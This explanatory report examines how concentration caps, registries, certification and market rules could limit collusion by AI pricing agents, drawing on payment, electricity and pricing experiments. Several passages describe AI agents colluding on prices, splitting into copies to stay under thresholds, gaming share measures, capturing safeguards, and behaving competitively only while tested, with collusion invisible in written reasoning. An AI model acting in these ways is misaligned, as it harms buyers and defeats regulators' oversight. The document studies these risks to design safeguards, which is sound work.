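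PhonePe argues that the cap is unnecessary. Its chief executive, Sameer Nigam, told Business Standard's conference that 600 million Indians had yet to join UPI and that PhonePe's share wasn't stopping anyone from competing for them. Its technology chief, Rahul Chari, says that any app can replace any other. That is a good argument against treating a 45 percent share as proof of market power, but it is less convincing about outages, because a user who has never set up a second app can't switch at the till. And if apps are so easy to replace, sending new users to a different one does those users little harm.

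NPCI did enforce a limit on one newcomer, WhatsApp, by letting it expand its payment service only in stages. It lifted that restriction on the same day it gave PhonePe and Google Pay their second extension. Limiting WhatsApp was easy because nobody yet depended on its payment service, but for several years the restriction held back one of the few companies with enough users to challenge the leaders.

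Even if every app complied with the cap, UPI could still be concentrated by merger-control standards. Three apps with 30 percent each and a fourth with 10 percent would satisfy the cap, but the HHI would be 2,800.

### What makes a limit enforceable?

PJM can enforce its limit, despite the gaps, because every offer passes through one operator before it takes effect. The operator knows who owns each plant, sees current demand and has a cost-based offer ready to substitute immediately. NPCI also has a central position and the participants' identities and data, but it has no remedy that works quickly without hurting users. Texas can easily identify its generators, but it counts installed capacity, which is a poor guide to who is pivotal on a given evening.

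A cost benchmark matters only for a limit that replaces prices, so India's cap and the position limits in futures markets don't need one. Markets where software agents trade or set prices vary widely in which of these conditions they meet.

| Market | Central operator | Records whose software decides | Live data | Cost benchmark | Remedy that works at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian battery bidding | Yes | No | Yes | Uncertain | Possible, but not in use |
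| Stock and futures exchanges | Yes, for each exchange | Partly, in the EU | Yes | No | Yes, cancelling orders |
| Online marketplaces | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Known only to sellers | Yes, hiding an offer |
| German petrol stations | No | No | Yes | Good, from wholesale prices | No |
| American apartment rentals | No | No | No | Poor | No |

Battery bidding comes closest to PJM's conditions. The Australian operator could ask each owner which provider's software it uses, then run a pivotal test by provider before every auction. Replacing the offers would be harder, because a battery's cost depends mainly on what its stored energy could earn later in the evening, while a gas plant's depends on today's fuel price. If the operator estimated that value too low, the battery would sell its charge too early and might be empty when people needed it most.

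Exchanges are the furthest ahead in identifying software. EU rules require trading firms to mark each algorithm-generated order with a code for the algorithm, and exchanges must be able to cancel a firm's orders. But each firm assigns its own codes, so they wouldn't reveal that two funds were renting the same AI model or using the same provider.

An online marketplace could act faster than any competition authority because it sees every price and can hide an offer in seconds. But a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale may gain from high prices, and one that also sells its own products competes with the sellers it would be policing. PJM reduces a similar problem with an outside monitor that publishes its complaints, though PJM has left many of them unresolved for years.

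Live data alone isn't enough. German petrol stations must report every price change to a government database within minutes, and officials can estimate margins from wholesale prices, so they could see margins rising almost as it happened. But nobody has to approve a station's price before it appears on the sign, so there is no step at which software could replace that price. Apartment rentals have neither live data nor a market operator. Landlords sign leases privately, one at a time, and the algorithm provider has the most complete data on current rents.

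## How could a limit on AI agents be designed, and how could it fail?

A limit on AI agents needs a measure, a period over which to apply it, a threshold, and a consequence for crossing the threshold. These choices affect one another. For example, an authority can set a low threshold if crossing it leads only to an inspection, but it needs much better evidence before it forces sellers to change their software.

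### What to measure, and for how long

For pricing software, the most informative measure is probably the share of a market's sales priced by one provider's program, excluding prices that sellers override. The provider's revenue would be a poor substitute because it can be a tiny fraction of those sales. Lease Rent Options, for example, earned only about $2 a month from each apartment whose rent it priced.

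The period over which a cap measures market share matters because shares can change quickly. Suppose a program prices 90 percent of sales on the three days a month when supplies run short, and 20 percent on the other 27. If daily sales are equal, its monthly average is 27 percent, so it would comply with a 30 percent cap despite dominating the market when buyers have the fewest alternatives. An authority could instead check the share every day and act if it exceeds 30 percent on more than 5 percent of days. That rule would catch this program, which exceeds 30 percent on 10 percent of days.

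A cap can only work if there are enough providers. A 30 percent cap requires at least four, since three could cover only 90 percent of the market. If only three good programs exist, the remaining tenth of sales must move to a worse one or back to manual pricing. A 60 percent cap requires only two providers, but it allows a provider-level HHI of up to 5,200. The 30 percent threshold that Eschenbaum found for batteries isn't an ordinary market share, so it is little help in choosing a cap.

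In the ten-seller market, where provider A prices 60 percent of sales, an authority could respond in four ways:

- It could inspect A's software to find out what it maximises and whose data it uses. A mistaken inspection costs little, but an inspection doesn't lower prices by itself.
- It could impose a surcharge that rises with A's share. The surcharge would have to reflect the harm to buyers, because even a doubled software fee may be small next to what sellers gain.
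- It could set a quota that stops A from adding clients. Existing clients would keep their software, so A's share would fall slowly, as with India's cap on payment apps.
- It could make some of A's users switch to another provider. This reduces concentration fastest, but its effect on prices depends on which program replaces A's.

### Two caps on eleven markets

Lee's pricing experiment, with four equal sellers and 11 combinations of models, allows a small test of a cap on the share of sellers that may use any one model. A 60 percent cap rules out the four markets in which every seller uses the same model. A 30 percent cap also rules out the six markets split between two models, leaving only the one in which each seller uses a different model.

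The table gives simple averages across the markets that each rule allows. The buyers' index is 0 when buyers do as well as under a monopoly and 1 when they do as well as under competition.

| Rule | Markets allowed | Average price | Average buyers' index | Highest collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 11 | $1.85 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| 60 percent cap | 7 | $1.72 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 30 percent cap | 1 | $1.41 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

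The 60 percent cap lowers the average price but still allows the most collusive market, the one shared by Gemini and Claude. In that market, 19 of 20 runs ended with near-monopoly profits, and the buyers' index was −0.01.

These averages also make the cap look better than it is, because a real cap would make sellers switch models rather than eliminate markets. When two of the four sellers in a uniform market switch to the same new model, the average price falls in eight of the 12 possible pairings of old and new model and rises in the other four. It rises whenever all four sellers start with DeepSeek, though by only 4 or 5 cents if the new model is GPT or Claude. Sellers could also meet the cap by using three models, but Lee didn't test any such market.

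The choice of measure can reverse the result. In the market shared by GPT and DeepSeek, each model has half the sellers, but DeepSeek's average price is lower. At the two models' average prices, the demand formula gives DeepSeek about 65 percent of sales, though GPT's prices drift too much for this figure to be precise. A 60 percent cap on each model's share of sales would therefore ban this market, where the average price was $1.55, but allow the Gemini and Claude market, where it was $2.08.

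The 30 percent cap's good result comes from a single combination of four models. Half of that market's runs ended near the competitive level, seven showed partial collusion and three came close to monopoly. Its low average may come from having only one Gemini seller, or from including GPT, whose prices rarely settle. Four different models that all behaved like Gemini would also satisfy the cap. Lee's main test shows no significant effect of mixing in any of the seven mixed markets, once corrected for the number of markets tested. A second test, with the same correction, shows an effect in two of them, with more collusion in the market shared by Gemini and Claude and less in the market with all four models.

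Bichler and colleagues compare pricing agents using two to six runs per comparison, and they treat the results as a ranking rather than as precise estimates. Lee's 20 runs per market are stronger evidence. They show that a market can comply with a 60 percent cap and remain almost as bad for buyers as a monopoly, but they still can't show where a cap should be set.

A second experiment gives no more support for forced mixing. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied markets with two sellers and rated the severity of collusion from 0 to 4. The average rating was 3.0 when both sellers used the same model and 3.2 when they used models from different companies.

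### Do concentration thresholds punish success?

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that concentration and high profits can both result from efficiency, because firms with lower costs grow. In recent work on mergers described by ProMarket, Dunaway, Espinola-Arredondo and Munoz-Garcia find that the HHI can conflict with buyers' interests because it leaves out efficiency gains.

The objection has some force for AI agents. If provider A has 60 percent of a market because its software cuts waste, a cap will push sellers towards worse software. Buyers gain only if the benefit of more competition outweighs the added waste.

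The Cournot formula gives a rough idea of how large that loss can be. Suppose a 30 percent cap makes three of A's six users move to a new provider, C, while every seller's share stays at 10 percent and the elasticity of demand stays at 2. With a conduct weight of 0.5, the average markup falls from 14 to 9.5 percent of the price, and buyers are better off unless the switch raises the three sellers' costs by more than about 17 percent. With a weight of 0.1, the break-even point is only about 3 percent. With a weight of zero, the cap doesn't lower markups, so any increase in costs hurts buyers. An authority therefore needs to estimate the conduct weight to tell whether forcing sellers off the best agent will help buyers.

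Past prices won't show where to set a cap either. Miller, Berry and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI* that demand, supply and the factors behind them determine both prices and the HHI, so a correlation between the two doesn't show what would happen if a policy reduced concentration. For example, one provider might gain clients because its software lowers costs and prices, while another loses share because its users have raised their prices. Data that pooled the two cases could suggest that concentration makes products cheaper. An authority would also be mistaking correlation for causation if it set a cap at whatever provider-level HHI seemed to go with higher prices.

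### Does the level matter, or only the change?

A cap limits the level of concentration, which may be the wrong measure. Nocke and Whinston (2022) find support in both theory and data for screening mergers on the change in the HHI rather than its level.

The four-seller Cournot example shows part of the reasoning. Sellers C and D each had a 12 percent share and costs of $94, and the price was $100. If they merge, the price stays at $100 only if the merged firm's costs fall to

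$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.24}{2}\right) = \$88$$

where 2 is the elasticity. The required saving is $6 however A and B divide the rest of the market. It depends on the merging firms' shares, which also determine the change in the HHI.

This is a good argument against relying on the level of concentration when the concern is that a merged firm will raise its own prices, which is the only kind of harm Nocke and Whinston analyze. But much of the concern about AI agents is about tacit collusion, where the number of independent rivals may matter in its own right.

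A rule based on changes is also harder to apply without a merger, because growth has no closing date at which to measure the change. Suppose a provider starts with 20 percent of a market and takes one percentage point a month from many tiny rivals. The provider-level HHI rises by 624 points over the first year but by no more than 63 in any month, so the growth would never trigger a monthly threshold of 100. An authority would have to add up changes over a year or more, and decide whether to treat growth through better software differently from growth through exclusive contracts or pooled data.

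### The case for a simple presumption

These objections are reasons not to treat a threshold as proof of harm, but an authority could still use one to decide who must explain themselves. A company can see what its software maximises more easily than an outside authority can. If crossing a threshold creates a presumption of harm that the provider may rebut, the provider has a reason to produce the evidence. It could show, for example, that it keeps clients' data separate and that each client's prices maximise only that client's profit.

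Without a presumption of harm, regulators would have to prove harm separately in every market. Eschenbaum could test for harm in Australia because the electricity market there publishes every bid and researchers can rerun its auctions. Hardly any other market has data that good. A presumption is also predictable, so providers can plan for it.

Miller and colleagues criticize careless uses of the HHI but accept that economic theory is consistent with presuming harm when a merger makes an already concentrated market more concentrated. Nocke and Whinston note that this presumption heavily influences American court decisions, although the basis for its form and level remains unclear.

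A presumption about algorithm providers would have a weaker basis, because it would also cover providers that grew without acquisitions, and because the field evidence comes from only a few markets. That evidence seems enough to justify inspections above a threshold, but it is much too thin to justify automatically moving sellers to different software.

### Splitting, reselling and stopping just short

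Whatever the threshold, a provider can try to look smaller than it is. If A splits its business among six companies with 10 percent of the market each, the provider-level HHI appears to fall from 4,600 to 1,600, below the American threshold of 1,800, even if no prices change. An agent could do something similar by copying itself and registering each copy as a separate participant.

Ownership records would prevent the simplest form of evasion, in which one owner stays under the limit by splitting its activity among several agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a unique cryptographic identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity, including agents that other agents help to create. An authority could then add up everything that one owner controls, much as futures regulators combine a trader's accounts.

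Ownership records wouldn't reveal that several independent companies sell the same model under different names. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes that registration also include a hash, a short code computed from an agent's architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Changing either produces a different hash and cancels the agent's certificate. This helps catch a provider that wins approval for one version and then installs another. It is much less useful against resellers because, although matching hashes show that two agents are the same, a reseller could avoid a match by altering a single weight.

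Companies that rent a model usually can't compute a hash of its weights, because only the AI developer has them. The developer would therefore have to report which providers build on its model. Officials could check these reports by giving the same sales data to agents that supposedly run on different models and comparing their prices. Similar prices wouldn't prove that the agents share a model, since separate models often behave alike, but they would show officials which agents to investigate.

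Baxi also limits how much money each agent may put at risk, based on its results in reliability tests. Ten agents with the same owner would have ten limits, so the registry would need to combine them. Another rule prevents what Baxi calls "tier laundering", in which a highly certified agent passes work to one that isn't qualified to do it. The second agent needs its own certificate, and the first remains liable for the second's actions.

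Stopping just below a threshold is harder to classify as evasion, because a provider that turns clients away at 29.9 percent has complied with the cap. But three such providers could still price almost 90 percent of a market, with a provider-level HHI of nearly 2,800. An agent with access to the exact method officials use to calculate its share may also find ways to lower the number without giving up influence, for instance by leaving unimportant sales to rivals.

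The secret trigger conditions that Tomašev and colleagues favour would make the limit harder to game, but they would also prevent honest providers from knowing when they will face intervention. A gradually rising surcharge would avoid much of this problem, because going from 29.9 to 30.1 percent would add almost nothing to the charge. Random inspections below the threshold would also help.

### Who sets the threshold?

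The authority that runs the limit would decide which providers gain or lose clients, so companies would have strong reasons to influence it. If the authority caps provider A at 30 percent, A's rivals receive business without having to win it. They will want a low cap, while A will argue for a wide market definition that makes its share look small. The exemption for banks' own apps in India's payment cap raises a similar concern.

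Baxi compares three ways to set thresholds and finds a weakness in each:

- Powerful companies or agents may capture a central authority and use it to protect themselves from newcomers.
- If participants vote, a group of agents can coordinate to lower the standards.
- If a formula sets the thresholds from participants' own results, they can try to manipulate those results.

Tomašev and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility that a group of agents could capture the safeguards and disable them or turn them against others, but they don't offer a detailed solution. Publishing decisions and appointing an outside monitor would make capture by companies easier to notice, though the monitor's complaints may go unanswered, as many have at PJM.

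Even an honest authority can entrench large providers by accident. If registration and testing cost each provider $500,000, one that prices a million apartments pays 50 cents per apartment, while a newcomer that prices 10,000 pays $50. The limit could then increase the concentration it was supposed to reduce, unless small providers face lighter requirements.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

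An authority could regulate agents' behaviour instead of their size. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that AI agents that reason in writing before they act should have to pass a test before they make market decisions. The paper leaves the full test for later but sets out some principles:

- Test cases must stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train a model to pass them.
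- Examiners should judge an agent by its prices and profits, whatever its instructions or written reasoning say. Low profits alone aren't enough, because an agent can also earn little by charging far too much.
- Each agent should face a variety of opponents, including copies of itself and programs that are known to collude or compete.
- A certificate should cover a fixed set of instructions, and retraining the model or changing those instructions should cancel it.

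A test of this kind would restrict a harmful agent with 5 percent of a market but not a harmless one with 60 percent. Lee's results are a reason for caution, because the same model can behave very differently depending on its rivals, and examiners can't try every combination. A certificate for one product, one region and one set of instructions would be more reliable than a general one, but companies would need many more of them.

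An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, price competitively during the test and collude afterwards, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars limited their emissions only during official tests. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity, because its written reasoning may not show any.

### What has reduced collusion in experiments?

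*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three ways to reduce collusion between two agents built on a DeepSeek model. The certification paper tested other methods on a smaller DeepSeek model. Their results are roughly comparable because both used the standard two-seller market, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.93.

| Method | Garra | *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* |
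|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.67 |
| Warning agents about monitoring | $1.58 | $1.62 |
| Telling agents to avoid collusion | not tested | $1.90 |
| Financial penalties | $1.51 | $1.64 |
| Adding a seller with random prices | $1.33 | not tested |
| Steering the model's internal activity | not tested | $1.49 |

Instructions are an unreliable way to limit AI agents. Telling the smaller model not to collude lowered the sellers' profits but raised their prices, so buyers and sellers were both worse off. A similar instruction worked better with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

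The two studies used quite different penalties. In the certification paper, the same language model, instructed to act as a warden, decided the fines, and prices hardly changed. Garra deducted expected damages from the profit reported to each agent, using a formula that multiplied the seller's accumulated overcharge by a probability of detection that rose with market prices. Neither agent knew the formula, yet the average price fell almost to the competitive level. A real authority would struggle to copy this, because the formula uses the competitive price, which authorities rarely know.

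The extra seller had the largest effect. It chose random prices around $1.47, and its presence lowered the competitive price to $1.38. The two agents priced below that level. Part of the fall comes from having another competitor, and a real extra seller would need products to sell and someone to cover its losses. Garra's figures come from seven runs per method, with the profit-focused instructions that Fish and colleagues had found to produce higher prices.

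Steering changes the model itself. The researchers compared its internal activity at moments that led to more collusion and moments that led to less, then used the difference to push the model towards competition as it reasoned. This also worked with three sellers and with models from another family. But pushing the other way produced the strongest collusion in the study, while other AI models judged the model's written reasoning to be no more collusive. A certificate based on steering would therefore depend on nobody being able to remove or reverse the steering.

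### Market rules with automatic sanctions

A marketplace could also punish suspicious patterns as they appear. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, two sellers repeatedly chose how much of two products to supply. Without rules, they often divided the market, and each took over one product. That raised the HHI for each product, so concentration was a sign of collusion.

Under the rules, software watched for high HHIs, specialisation, simultaneous changes in output and unusually stable output. A seller flagged by the software received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and finally a suspension. Sellers could earn relief by returning to a less divided market.

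For such a penalty to deter a seller that cares only about profit, it must satisfy

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from collusion, $p$ is the chance that the rules catch it and $S$ is the resulting loss. If collusion adds $1,000 and the chance is one in four, the loss must be at least $4,000.

Under rules backed by warnings and penalties, severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. A ban written into the agents' instructions, without penalties, reduced it only to 44.4 percent. Of the 90 runs under the enforced rules, 81 involved at least one warning or penalty.

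The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The study defined severe collusion by the HHI and specialisation, two of the things the rules punished. Total profits fell by only 16 percent, and the fines may account for some of that. The sellers could have evened out their shares without competing much harder. The condition for relief was also loose, because it allowed an HHI of up to 6,500 for a product, which two sellers can meet even if one makes 77 percent of the sales. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and they haven't yet tested the rules with more than two sellers.
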